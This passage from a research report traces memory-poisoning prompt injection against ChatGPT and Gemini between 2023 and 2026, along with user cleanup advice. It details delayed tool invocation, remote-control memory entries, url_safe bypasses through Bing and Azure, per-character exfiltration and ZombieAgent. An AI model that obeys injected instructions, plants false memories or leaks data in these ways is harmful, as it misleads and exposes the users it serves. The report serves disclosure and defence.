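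She does better by asking whether each entry is true and whether she wants it to affect future answers. She then deletes the birth date and the picture, as well as the lighthouse and crime-novel entries that ChatGPT saved by mistake. The lighthouse entry resembles one in Dash and colleagues' data. A user asked for a more interesting occupation for someone, and ChatGPT saved the new occupation, creative director at a sustainable fashion brand, as a memory. The physiotherapist doesn't have to work out which of her false entries came from an attacker, because a wrong occupation will spoil her answers whoever put it there.

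This check doesn't catch the entries about shoes and short answers. She has no particular objection to either, and she knows that ChatGPT picks up preferences from passing remarks, so she may assume it learned these the same way. Yet they could do more harm than the absurd birth date. The shoe entry could lead her to buy from the attacker's client, and the entry about short answers could remove the cautions she would want to see when she asks about a medicine.

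After a suspected attack, she could apply a stricter rule and delete every preference she can't trace to something she said. This would probably catch both entries. It would also delete some useful ones, but she can restate a preference in a few seconds. The rule is more tedious to apply to a longer list. ChatGPT had saved an average of about 32 entries for each of the 65 people in Dash and colleagues' data who had any, and Rehberger's document could add dozens more at once.

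### Clearing the whole list

Clearing the whole memory list removed every planted entry, including the one about running shoes and the maintenance message, so the user didn't have to recognise which entries were planted. Documents could still make ChatGPT save memories, however, so reading another one of the same kind could plant new entries.

Clearing all of ChatGPT's memories deletes the legitimate entries along with the injected ones. The technology site The Windows Club warns that users can't recover a cleared memory and have to supply the details again. This is difficult because ChatGPT saved most of the entries on its own, and the user may never have read them. She can reduce the loss by copying the list into a document first and restoring the entries she recognises. She still has to judge each entry, but those she is unsure about now stay deleted, whereas they would have stayed in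 memory if she had gone through the list with the trash icon.

The memory list did not show what an attacker had deleted. After a complete wipe like the one Rehberger demonstrated, a user would probably notice that the list was empty or that ChatGPT had stopped using details about her. A single missing entry would be much harder to spot. Rehberger did not test this, but ChatGPT could delete individual memories on request, so injected text could plausibly have made it do so too. Suppose the physiotherapist's list had once included an eleventh entry about her nut allergy, and the document had made ChatGPT delete it. The remaining ten entries would show no trace of the deletion. If she then asked for a cake recipe, trusting ChatGPT to leave out nuts, it might include almonds.

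To undo that damage, she needed a copy of what the attacker deleted. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days, but for its own safety work and debugging. If she had never copied the list herself, her best hope was probably the data export. It should still have included the message in which the model first saved the allergy, unless she had deleted that chat.

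## December 2024 to February 2025: false memories in Gemini, with no announced fix

In the autumn of 2024, Johann Rehberger paid for a month of Gemini Advanced to see whether a document could alter Gemini's new saved info feature. He found that it could and reported this to Google in December. When he published the attack in February 2025, Google had not announced a fix.

Gemini was harder to attack than ChatGPT had been in May because it restricted the use of sensitive tools while reading outside material. Rehberger had found a way around this restriction a year earlier, before Gemini had a memory feature.

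### A protection that lasted one turn

In November 2023 Gemini was still called Bard, and its tools were called extensions. Some looked up flights, hotels or YouTube videos, while the Workspace extension could open the user's emails and documents. Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini* describes a test in which hidden instructions made Bard call four extensions at once, including those for flights and hotels but not Workspace.

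Rehberger concluded that Google had foreseen the danger. If outside material entered the chat, Bard would not use its more sensitive tools in the same turn (the user's message and the reply to it). Other vendors had not yet adopted this protection, which resembles what he later proposed to OpenAI for ChatGPT's memory tool.

The restriction lasted only one turn, but anything the attacker had put into the first reply was still in the conversation when the model wrote the second.

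### Delayed tool invocation

Rehberger's way around the restriction, delayed tool invocation, splits the attack across two turns. In the first, instructions in the document cause the assistant to write a conditional request into the chat: run a certain tool if the user says a certain word. The assistant hasn't called a sensitive tool yet, so the restriction has nothing to block. In the second turn, the user says the word for her own reasons. The model treats her reply as meeting the condition and calls the tool as if she had asked for it.

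In the 2023 version, the attacker's text was in an email. After Bard read the email, the user's next request made Bard find a document about cats in the user's Google Drive and print its contents.

For the attack on saved info, Rehberger uploaded a document that was mostly ordinary text about Albert Einstein and asked Gemini to summarise it. Embrace The Red shows a normal summary followed by the conditional request and an offer to tell him more about Einstein. When he accepted the offer, Gemini saved that his nickname was Wunderwuzzi, that he was 102 years old, that he liked ice cream and cookies, and that he thought the Earth was flat. When he later asked Gemini his age, it used the false entry.

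The condition covered "no" as well as "yes" and "sure", so declining the offer would also have triggered the attack. To avoid it, the user would have had to change the subject, leave the chat or notice the conditional request. The request was visible in the summary, but Rehberger expects such lines to become harder to spot as assistants write longer answers. He compares the attack to phishing because the attacker has to get the user to keep talking, which he thought was probably not difficult.

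Rehberger says the notice Gemini showed when it saved the entries was clear. A user who saw it could have followed its link to the saved-info page and deleted the entries within a minute.

### Low likelihood, low impact

Google classified the attack as an abuse-related risk with low likelihood and low impact. In its ticket, Google left open the possibility that the product team would still fix the flaw, and Rehberger promised to update his post if that happened. A year later, the post had no such update.

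Google had some grounds for its "low likelihood" assessment. The user had to open a hostile document in Gemini and then give a suitable reply, and until late February 2025 only paying subscribers had access to saved info. There was no sign of victims. The OECD's AI-generated entry *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* classes the case as a hazard rather than an incident because it had happened only in research.

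Rehberger answered that a false memory can still do significant harm to an individual user, because it may influence later answers and decisions. If one user in a million has a planted memory about her medical history, the average harm across all users is tiny, but she may still get dangerous advice.

In August 2025, three other researchers gave the same attack a very different likelihood rating. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) adapted a method that carmakers use to assess cyber risks. It scored each attack on Gemini from 0 to 3 on six factors: equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge of the target, preparation time and what the user has to do. An attacker with a laptop, a computer science degree and the victim's email address could prepare most of the attacks within a day, and the victim only had to do something routine. Going by the paper's description, the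 six scores are 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2. They average 2.5, and anything from 2.4 up counts as "very likely".

The paper nevertheless rates the overall risk of planted saved info as low, because its summary table lists the impact as negligible. The text, however, describes the effect on the user's safety as minor, which would make the risk medium under the paper's own matrix.

The paper also rates an attack's effect on daily life partly by how hard it is to undo, and it assumes a planted memory has none. Deleting one known entry is easy and would count as a minor effect. If the user first has to notice that something is wrong and then search her list, "some effort" seems a fairer description. Counting that work would raise the impact to moderate and the risk to high.

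### Two warnings from 2024

Rehberger had reported delayed tool invocation to Google in November 2023, more than a year before he reported the memory attack. Google confirmed that it was tracking the issue.

Google fixed a data leak through images in Bard before Rehberger reported delayed tool invocation, so the dates don't support accounts suggesting that Google restricted a leak channel in response. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* describes the leak, which was much like the one in ChatGPT. Rehberger reported it on 19 September 2023, and Google confirmed on 19 October that it was fixed.

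Because of the earlier fix, an attacker using the new technique could bring a private document into the chat but had no obvious way to get it out. In early 2024, Rehberger thought this limited the impact, but he warned that the impact would be high if someone found another leak or if Google gave the assistant a tool that could write as well as read. Saved info, launched that November, came with such a tool. A false age saved there does its harm inside the user's own account, so the attack didn't need a way to get data out.

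The other half of the warning came true in the spring of 2025, when Tenable found new ways to get data out of Gemini. Google had by then restricted both images and links in Gemini's replies. Tenable's *The Trifecta* explains that the researchers instead used the browsing tool, which fetches web pages for Gemini to summarise. A plain instruction to send the user's saved info to an outside site failed because Gemini recognised it as suspicious. But Gemini's "Show thinking" display revealed the format the model uses to call the browsing tool. When the researchers imitated that format, Gemini put a test user's saved info into a web address and requested the page, which sent the data to their server without any image, link or request for permission.

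An attacker would still have needed to get the instructions into Gemini, for example through a web page the user asked it to summarise. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* says the user's location could leak the same way.

A second route was the user's search history. A hostile website could add searches to it, and a version of Gemini that used the history to personalise answers would treat them as instructions. According to Tenable's *Gemini Search Personalization Model*, Gemini could then produce a link containing the user's saved info. Clicking the link would leak that info.

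These attacks read the list, while Rehberger's attack wrote to it. An attacker could in principle have combined the two, as Rehberger did with ChatGPT in SpAIware, by planting an entry that told Gemini to keep sending data out through the browsing tool. No one is known to have demonstrated this, and a standing instruction might have raised the same suspicion as Tenable's first attempt.

### What Google changed later

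Rehberger had recommended that Gemini ask the user to confirm each new memory and, once the chat contained outside text, any sensitive action. Google introduced confirmations in 2025, but it never said that they covered saved info. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), published on 13 June, gives deleting a calendar event as its example. A longer Google statement, which Nassi, Cohen and Yair put on their study's website, lists risky operations that involve Workspace data, several apps at once or device control. Saving a memory might count as an operation involving Workspace data, but the statement doesn't mention it.

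Some evidence suggests that Google had tightened memory writes without announcing it. Or Yair, one of the three researchers, works for the security company SafeBreach and continued the project there. SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026) says that the team's earlier attacks, which used delayed tool invocation through calendar invitations, could trigger Gemini's other tools but never got it to save a memory. Yair suspected a stricter check on long-term features. Google may have added one after Rehberger's report, or Gemini may have treated calendar entries differently from uploaded documents. The failed attempts cast some doubt on the team's "very likely" rating for planted memories, which relied on Rehberger's demonstration rather than one of their own.

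By the summer of 2025 Google had blocked the original technique more broadly, and Gemini refused every conditional request of the old kind that Yair planted. It seemed to check whether the user's "yes" made sense as an answer to what Gemini had just said. Yair got past the check by having Gemini ask for permission in a way the user would not understand or hear, along with a harmless question she would answer. In his demonstration, which began with a phone notification, Gemini saved the false name "Danny".

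SafeBreach reported this on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, Google confirmed that an improved content classifier, software that screens incoming text for hostile instructions, stopped both the notification attacks and the delayed tool invocation. This is the first documented fix for a method of planting saved info. The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence that anyone had used Yair's technique in a real attack.

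| Reported to Google | What the attack did | Google's response |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Leaked the chat through an image | Fixed within a month |
| November 2023 | Used delayed tool invocation to open a private document | Said it was tracking the issue |
| December 2024 | Used delayed tool invocation to plant saved info | Rated it low likelihood and low impact; announced no fix by publication |
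| 4 April 2025 | Leaked saved info through search history | Paid a bounty and withdrew the vulnerable model; described the fix on 25 July |
| 16 April 2025 | Leaked saved info through the browsing tool | Rated it S2 in severity and paid a bounty; fixed it by 18 June |
| August 2025 | Planted saved info through a phone notification | Confirmed a fix in November |

Google took about two months to fix the browsing leak. A confirmed fix for planting memories came eleven months after Rehberger's report, and in response to someone else's report. Like OpenAI, Google publicly fixed a leak faster than it fixed false memories, though it had also initially classified both of Tenable's findings as abuse risks.

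A classifier judges the wording of a text, so a new wording may get past it. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (2026), Gavish, a member of Google's security team, accepts that nobody can solve this kind of attack once and move on. Nassi and colleagues had proposed barring Gemini from updating saved info after a tool had brought in outside data, a rule that doesn't depend on wording. The rule would have stopped the Einstein attack if it lasted for the whole chat. They also suggested running a request twice, with and without the outside text, to see whether the result changed. Without the Einstein document, a bare "yes" would probably not have led Gemini to save an age of 102.

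Confirmation would help less if Gemini asked for it in the chat, because Yair's attack worked by faking that kind of exchange. A separate button whose wording the model could not alter would be harder to fake. Google's help page for saved info does not describe either kind of confirmation.

### Cleaning up saved info

In early 2025, a Gemini user who suspected an attack could check her saved memories more easily than a ChatGPT user could. Google's instructions implied that Gemini saved only what users typed in or asked it to save. If so, an entry she had neither typed in nor requested was a strong warning, whereas an unrequested entry in ChatGPT meant little. She might still have forgotten an old request, and there is no count from real Gemini lists to compare with those from ChatGPT.

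A user who found the false entry could delete it on the saved-info page, and still can. But the next hostile document could put it back, as in ChatGPT after September 2024. OpenAI's fix had at least made some planted entries inactive, whereas Rehberger's false facts in Gemini stayed active. Until Google blocked the technique, users had to protect themselves by being careful with strangers' documents and checking the list regularly.

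Google made the November 2025 fix on its own servers, so users didn't need an app update, as they did for OpenAI's Mac fix. But a classifier that screens incoming text doesn't remove what Gemini has already saved, and neither Google's public statements nor SafeBreach's account mentions a search for older planted entries. Saved info is tied to the account, so an entry planted through a user's phone could keep affecting answers on their laptop after the fix. Deleting the entry from the account's list should remove it from both.

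Tenable's attacks copied the user's saved info without adding anything to it, so a victim who checked her list afterwards would have found only her own entries. Deleting them would not have removed the attacker's copy.

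## 2025 to January 2026: blocked leaks reopen while memories can still be planted

After OpenAI's September 2024 fix, SpAIware entries were dormant in updated apps, and an attacker could change one only by getting the user to open another hostile document. Within weeks, Johann Rehberger found a kind of planted memory that makes ChatGPT fetch its instructions from a web page, which the attacker can rewrite at any time.

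### Remote control through a planted memory

Rehberger presented the attack at the Black Hat Europe conference in late 2024 and described it in Embrace The Red's *AI Domination*. The user asks ChatGPT to open an issue, a public discussion page on the programming site GitHub. Text on the page makes ChatGPT save standing instructions to memory. From then on, whenever the user starts a conversation or types "hello", ChatGPT opens another issue written by the attacker and carries out the instruction in it. Rehberger had planned for ChatGPT to open this issue once a day but made it do so more often for the demonstration.

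ChatGPT reuses its copy of a page it has already opened, so a single address would have kept returning the first instruction. Rehberger had ChatGPT keep a number in its memory, raise it by one before each visit, and open the issue with that number. He could then give new instructions by writing issues 1, 2, 3 and so on.

One of these issues changed the user's name in ChatGPT's memory. Another made ChatGPT draw a picture based on what it remembered about the user. By then, earlier issues had planted memories that the user was called Neo, lived in the Matrix and was 102 years old.

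This makes cleanup harder because the user has to delete the entry that fetches instructions as well as the false name and age, and nothing in the memory list connects them. If she overlooks the fetching entry, the next issue can put the false facts back.

The attack also needed a way past url_safe, OpenAI's check on web addresses. Rehberger found that the check accepted GitHub, where anyone can publish a page. An attacker could use GitHub to bring instructions in but not to get data out, because only its owner, Microsoft, can see which addresses visitors request there. To get data out, he needed a site that url_safe accepted, that received data through an ordinary page request, and that let the attacker read those requests afterwards. Microsoft's Azure cloud storage met all three conditions, including the last, because it gives each customer a log of requests to their account. Rehberger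 opened an account, changed ChatGPT's instructions to send data there, and read the user's information in the log.

He reported this way around the url_safe check to OpenAI in early October 2024, when the apps had only just received the check. According to his post, the September fix covered the iPhone app as well as the Mac app, a detail missing from his earlier account of SpAIware.

### A browsing model with no access to memories

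The security company Tenable was also testing ChatGPT that winter. Its researchers concluded that ChatGPT passed web pages to a second model, called SearchGPT, which read them without access to the user's memories or conversation. A hostile page that took control of SearchGPT therefore could not make it reveal private information or change the user's memory list.

Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes how an attacker could get around this separation:

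1. The attacker leaves a comment containing instructions on a popular blog or news site.
2. A user asks ChatGPT to summarise the article, and ChatGPT passes the page to SearchGPT.
3. SearchGPT follows the comment and ends its summary with further instructions, this time addressed to ChatGPT.
4. ChatGPT reads the summary as part of its own conversation, follows the instructions and saves a memory.

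The separation kept the user's data away from SearchGPT, but SearchGPT's text still reached a model that could write to memory. In Rehberger's attack on Gemini, too, the assistant's own reply carried the attacker's instructions past a restriction on outside text.

Because the comment sits on someone else's website, the user can't protect herself by avoiding suspicious sites. Tenable also found a way to hide the extra instructions in the summary, which she might otherwise have noticed. A fault in the ChatGPT website kept part of the first line of a block of code off the screen, although the model could still read it. The "Memory updated" notice did appear in the researchers' test.

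Tenable had trouble reporting the problem. It asked OpenAI for a security contact on 23 December 2024, and OpenAI repeatedly referred it to the bug bounty site Bugcrowd, which Tenable said it could not use. On 30 December an OpenAI employee confirmed that Tenable had the right address, and Tenable sent its full report. Between 12 January and 16 March 2025 Tenable asked six times for an update. The published timeline records no answer, and the advisory lists no solution.

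### Bing links that passed the check

Three weeks earlier, on 10 December, Tenable had reported a leak channel that such a memory could use. According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025), url_safe always accepted addresses on bing.com, Microsoft's search engine. Bing gives every page in its results a bing.com address that forwards visitors to the page. An attacker could therefore get his own site listed in Bing and use the site's forwarding address, which passed the check but sent the request to the attacker's server.

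These addresses are fixed, so ChatGPT couldn't add a user's words to them. Tenable instead registered a separate page for each letter of the alphabet and had ChatGPT load the pages in the order that spelled out the data. Rehberger used the same method in 2023, but he relied on the few image addresses that url_safe happened to accept, while Tenable could get a dependable supply through Bing.

In November 2025, Tenable combined these findings in *HackedGPT*, which lists seven vulnerabilities and techniques. One demonstration plants a memory that makes ChatGPT leak private information through Bing links in every later response. This nearly repeats SpAIware, more than a year after OpenAI fixed the original. The attack can also begin with a question that leads ChatGPT to search the web, so the user has to do even less than in 2024. The researchers set up a site about a made-up team, the LLM Ninjas,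 and showed the hostile text only to SearchGPT. Asking ChatGPT about the team was enough to trigger it.

Tenable did most of its research on GPT-4o, and OpenAI released GPT-5 before Tenable published. The researchers ran their phishing and search demonstrations on both models and also showed GPT-5 leaking data after reading a hostile blog comment. They labelled the memory demonstration as GPT-4o only.

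The blog-comment test on GPT-5 used the same handover from SearchGPT to ChatGPT and the same Bing links as the memory attack, so those two parts still worked on the newer model. The test doesn't establish whether GPT-5 would also have saved the memory, and Tenable doesn't report that it refused. GPT-4o was still available to users who preferred it.

SecurityWeek's *Researchers Hack ChatGPT Memories and Web Search Features* reported that OpenAI had patched some of the seven findings. In January 2026, OpenAI explained that a list of trusted sites is not enough, partly because of forwarding links. Its new check looks at the exact address instead of the site's reputation. Embrace The Red dates the stricter check to around August 2025 and credits it with stopping the attacks Rehberger had shown at Black Hat. The post also notes that the check addresses leaks and is not claimed to stop prompt injection,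 so there is no reason to think from it that planting memories became harder.

### Memories planted through a link

An attack could start with a click on a link, even if the user gave ChatGPT nothing to read. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) describes links to ChatGPT's own website that contain a ready-made message. As soon as a logged-in user clicked one, the site submitted the message as if she had typed it. Tenable's example asks ChatGPT to answer only "yes" from then on and to save this instruction in memory.

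The text arrived as the user's own request, so a rule against saving memories from outside documents would not have helped, and the website itself had to be fixed. Tenable reported the problem on 15 April 2025, and OpenAI had rolled out a fix to everyone by 30 April. Six days later, Tenable found that the links still worked. On 11 July OpenAI said it had improved url_safe and begun checking information that browsers send with each request to show whether it came from another site.

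In October 2025 the browser security company LayerX reported another way to plant memories through a link, supposedly without a visible message. When someone is logged in to a website, her browser attaches proof of this to every request it sends there. If the site doesn't check where a request came from, a hostile page can make the browser send one without her knowledge, an attack called cross-site request forgery. LayerX says it used a forged request to put instructions into ChatGPT's memory from any browser, and that users of OpenAI's new Atlas browser were especially exposed because Atlas keeps them logged in.

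This would be a serious but ordinary flaw, since web developers have known for many years how to prevent forged requests. But the evidence is too thin to count it as an established write path. LayerX withheld the technical details, and The Hacker News' *New ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2025) relays the company's account without an independent test or a comment from OpenAI. LayerX also doesn't explain how its request relates to the check that OpenAI had added in July.

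Two of LayerX's more alarming claims also need qualification. It says the planted memory can "execute remote code", but in its illustration ChatGPT writes a script that downloads code from an outside server, which the user would still have to run. ChatGPT also added a mild warning. The company's figure that Atlas users are "up to 90%" more exposed comes from a test of 103 malicious web pages, of which Atlas stopped six. That test measured protection against phishing and did not involve memory.

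### ZombieAgent

The security company Radware reported its attack to OpenAI on 26 September 2025. By then, users could link ChatGPT to services such as Gmail, Outlook and Google Drive through a feature called Connectors. Radware's *ZombieAgent*, by its researcher Zvika Babo, gives the clearest account of what OpenAI had done about memory in the meantime. It describes two restrictions:

- If ChatGPT used Connectors in a chat, it could not use memory in the same chat. This was meant to stop a hostile email from planting a memory.
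- ChatGPT would not open an attacker's web address that came from a memory. This would have stopped Rehberger's remote control, which depended on an address stored in memory.

OpenAI had therefore gone further than in 2024, when it only blocked the leak. But the first restriction closed only one way of writing to memory, and the second blocked one use of a planted memory without removing it from the account.

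Babo found that the first restriction stopped ChatGPT from accessing memory after opening an email, but not from reading its memories first and then opening the user's email. Files the user shared could also still create, change and delete memories. His attack begins with such a file, which plants two entries. One makes ChatGPT look for an email with a certain subject line before answering any message, and follow the instructions in it. The other makes ChatGPT save any sensitive information the user mentions.

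The second restriction did not apply to the first entry, which contains no web address; the addresses were in the attacker's email. OpenAI had also stopped ChatGPT from adding data to an address. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* (2026) presents this change as a response to ShadowLeak, an earlier attack by Radware. Babo again used one fixed address per character, with a separate set for each position in a block of text to keep the characters in order. A block of *b* letters and digits needs 36 × *b* addresses, or 360 for ten characters, and the attacker only has to generate this list once.

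A planted instruction to save sensitive information creates a new difficulty for cleanup because the entries it produces can be true. Suppose a user mentions a diagnosis in passing, and ChatGPT saves it because of the instruction. When she later reviews her saved memories, checking whether each entry is true would expose a false age but give her no reason to delete the diagnosis. She would have to find the instruction itself to understand that the diagnosis was saved because an attacker wanted her private details collected in one place.

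Radware also showed that an attacker could do harm without leaking data by changing a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give dangerous advice.

Bugcrowd reproduced the attack by 30 September, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, almost twelve weeks after the first report. Radware doesn't describe the fix, and neither its account nor SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* mentions OpenAI removing entries that such files had already planted. A user who had shared a hostile file in October would apparently have had to find the two instructions herself, along with anything ChatGPT had saved because of them.

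### Could a dormant entry start working again?

Between 2024 and early 2026, researchers repeatedly found new leak channels in ChatGPT after OpenAI had closed old ones. A dormant entry might therefore start leaking again, but nobody is known to have demonstrated this. Rehberger, Tenable and Radware all used entries written for the leak channel open at the time. Whether an older entry would also have worked has to be inferred from its contents.

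A SpAIware entry from July 2024 would probably have stayed dormant. It names only the attacker's own server, so the discovery that url_safe accepts Bing links would not have reactivated it, and the later check is even stricter.

The entry from Rehberger's remote-control demonstration is different because it doesn't contain a leak channel. Suppose an attacker had planted such an entry in October 2024 and OpenAI had blocked Azure storage a month later. The attacker could have rewritten the GitHub page in December to use Bing links, and the leak would have resumed the next time the user opened a chat. Rehberger came close to showing this when he changed the instructions to send data to Azure, but he did not show an entry leaking data again after a fix.

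OpenAI's ban on opening addresses from memory should have made such entries dormant too, but only as long as the ban held. An attacker who found a way around it could write instructions for whatever leak channel was open by then.

The table sets out the main cases. Its last column is inference.

| What the planted entry makes ChatGPT do | What blocked it | What might make it work again |
|---|---|---|
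| Put the conversation into an address on the attacker's server | The url_safe check added to the apps in September 2024 | An app that lacks the check |
| Load fixed addresses, one for each character | The later check, if the addresses are not in OpenAI's index | OpenAI's crawler finding and recording those pages |
| Fetch instructions from a page the attacker can edit | The ban on opening addresses from memory | A way around the ban, after which the attacker can choose a new leak channel |
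| Find and follow an email with a certain subject line | The December 2025 fix | A way around that fix, after which the attacker can send a new email |

The second case could arise without any mistake or new discovery. If an attacker plants an entry that refers to 36 pages not yet in OpenAI's index of public pages, the check blocks those pages. When the crawler reaches them a few weeks later, the same entry might start to leak data. Embrace The Red points out that anyone with a larger website probably already has 36 suitable pages in the index. Rehberger suggests preventing ChatGPT from opening the same address more than once in a session, which would make it much harder to spell out a word with repeated letters.

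New product features could have a similar effect. An instruction to read a certain email does nothing if no email account is connected, but ChatGPT could carry it out if the user connects Gmail a year later. An attacker would have had to foresee the feature, though vendors often announce such plans.

Old entries may rarely revive, because ChatGPT would still have to load them and a newer model would have to follow instructions written for an older one. Rehberger's first SpAIware page stopped working within weeks when something in ChatGPT changed. An old entry might fail for the same reason, and the attacker couldn't test it in the victim's account. The attacker can reword the page that an entry fetches, but can't reword the entry's instruction to fetch it.

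However, a revived entry might do more harm than it could have originally. When Rehberger planted his first memories, a new chat began with little information about the user beyond the memory list. ChatGPT later began loading information from past conversations too, and Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* demonstrated another way around url_safe to send that information to an outside server. An entry from 2024 that became active in 2025 could therefore have leaked conversations from before the attack.

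New leak channels continued to appear in 2026. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes one that used website address lookups instead of links or images. ChatGPT can run code in an environment that is supposed to have no internet access, but the environment could still look up the numerical address behind a website's name. The researchers hid a user's data in the names it looked up. OpenAI finished fixing this on 20 February 2026. The attack began with a prompt that the user pasted into the chat, and no one tested whether a planted memory could have started it.

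OpenAI also offers a Lockdown Mode for people at higher risk of attack. Willison (2026) argued in June that its existence implies ChatGPT's default settings do not reliably stop a determined attacker from getting data out. If so, a user who knows her memory list contains a dormant entry has good reason to delete it rather than rely on the fix.

### How often models accepted planted memories in 2026

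Two studies published in 2026 measured how easily outside text can still get into an assistant's memory. In the larger, *Hidden in Memory*, published in May, Pulipaka and colleagues ran 700 trials on each of six models current that spring. In 500 of each model's trials, the false memory was about the user's preferences or beliefs, or how the assistant should behave in conversation. In the other 200, it was meant to change how the assistant used tools or handled files. A trial counted as a success only if the saved memory kept the attacker's intended meaning.

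The table shows the share of trials in which the model saved the false memory when it controlled its own memory tool, as in ChatGPT's 2024 design.

| Model | Memories about preferences and conversation | Memories about later actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% |
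| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% |

Claude's 6.5% would be 13 of 200 trials, although the paper's text gives 15. By either count, Claude resisted this kind of memory far better than the others, often by openly refusing.

The attacker's effort made a large difference. The researchers had one language model propose wordings for the hidden instructions and another criticise the failures, repeating this until they had a template that worked across many documents. With a simpler method, a fake user review at the end of the document, GPT-5.5 saved only 4.2% of the memories about preferences and conversation, while DeepSeek still saved 79%. OpenAI's models had apparently become good at ignoring crude attempts but not at resisting a carefully tuned one.

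The software around the model also mattered. GPT-5.5 accepted nearly everything in a setup that imitated ChatGPT, but less in setups that imitated Claude and Gemini, which present documents and memory tools to the model differently. So OpenAI could probably make memories harder to plant without training a new model.

To test whether the results carried over to finished products, the researchers tried 25 attacks by hand on the assistants' websites. ChatGPT running GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each saved the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi did in 22. These tests show that false memories could be planted in real products, but not how often an average attack would work, because the researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded. That choice probably explains why Claude did so much worse here than in the laboratory.

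The study also measured how often a stored memory changed the assistant's behaviour. When the false memory was in GPT-5.5's context, it influenced the model's behaviour in 54% of conversations on related subjects and in none on unrelated subjects. For tasks with tools, the figures were 79% on related subjects and 13% on unrelated ones. A user could therefore see no sign of a planted memory for weeks, until she raised a related subject.

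Pulipaka and colleagues also tested instructions telling the model not to save memories from outside documents. A simple version barely helped GPT-5.5, which still saved 94.6% of the false memories about preferences and conversation. A version refined by repeated automated testing cut this to 1.2%, but the share rose to 15.2% once the attackers could adapt to the defence. For Kimi, the share rose from 6.2% to 64.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had accepted most planted memories without any defence, saved none in either case.

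The second study, from July, concerns assistants that handle email and calendars. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent hostile messages to five experimental memory systems, each running on four models. On average, the systems stored the attacker's content about 98% of the time and later acted on it about 60% of the time. The model labelled "ChatGPT" in the paper's charts is GPT-5.4-mini running inside the researchers' own software, so the figures don't describe OpenAI's product.

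The 98% also isn't directly comparable to the rates in *Hidden in Memory*, because most of these systems save nearly everything they read, so the attacker didn't have to get a model to store anything. The detection result is more informative. When Torres and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to look for prompt injection, it caught 85% of the messages that gave blunt orders but only 6% of those that stated a false fact or made a polite request. A fake email announcing a colleague's new address looks like many genuine emails, and an assistant that relies on it may send confidential documents meant for her to the attacker.

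The researchers had more success with a strict checklist that scored each candidate memory on points such as its source, whether it contradicted other memories and whether it could change the assistant's behaviour. On three of the four models, it cut the share of hostile memories stored to an average of 15%. The fourth, the small Llama 3.1 8B, did poorly with the checklist and stored 77%. None of the simulated attackers knew about the checklist, so the study did not test it against the kind of adaptation that weakened the defences in *Hidden in Memory*.

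## 2026: planted memories outside the laboratory, and who must remove them

In the cases so far, researchers planted the memories in test accounts. The best evidence that anyone else has tried it involves ordinary companies that wanted AI assistants to recommend them.

### "Summarize with AI" links

Many websites have a button labelled "Summarize with AI", which opens the reader's assistant with a request already typed in to summarise the page. On 10 February 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported that some companies had added a second request, telling the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Tenable had reported links of this kind to OpenAI in April 2025.

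Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in fields that included finance, health, legal services and recipes. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Most of the published examples ask the assistant to treat a site as a good source on some subject. The most aggressive prompts were meant to save a whole passage of advertising copy, including product features. Microsoft traced the trend to free tools such as CiteMET, a software package that adds these buttons to a website. The tools' makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

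The sample links in the report lead to ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity, Grok and Microsoft's Copilot. None lead to Gemini, although the searches Microsoft recommends to companies include Gemini's name.

These are counts of attempts, and Microsoft doesn't say how many people clicked the links or how many assistants saved the entry. It shows an assistant's memory list with a planted entry, but the website in that demonstration is fictional. The report's finance chief, who signs a large contract on an assistant's biased advice, is also fictional. Microsoft says success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

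ChatGPT users may have had some protection by then. According to Tenable, OpenAI changed its website in 2025 to stop messages in links from being submitted automatically. If the change worked as intended, clicking a link would only have placed the message in the text box. A reader who wanted the summary might well still have pressed "send" without reading the whole message.

Some of the 31 companies probably succeeded in planting memories, because the request reaches the assistant as the user's own message, and assistants with memory are supposed to remember things when a user asks. But no one has published a count of the resulting entries. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, overstates the number of companies as more than 50, which is apparently the number of prompts.

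A memory planted through a link leaves clearer evidence than one planted through a document, because the instruction appears in the chat as a message from the user. For the same reason, an automatic check such as Dash and colleagues' keyword search would wrongly count a memory planted by a company as one of the few that the user had requested.

Microsoft advises people to check where a link leads before clicking, review their assistant's memories and delete any they don't remember creating. In ChatGPT, that last rule would also remove most ordinary entries. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain its recommendations and provide references. This might reveal a planted preference, but a model can also give plausible reasons for a choice that a memory entry has influenced.

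### Exercises and incidents

There is still no well-documented case of a person outside a test who had to remove a hostile memory from ChatGPT or Gemini.

MITRE, which assigns reference numbers to software flaws, also maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE labels each case study as either an exercise or an incident. The July 2026 version lists Rehberger's 2024 attack on ChatGPT's memory as an exercise (MITRE, 2026). It also lists ZombieAgent, Radware's 2025 attack, as an exercise and describes it as a "proof-of-concept".

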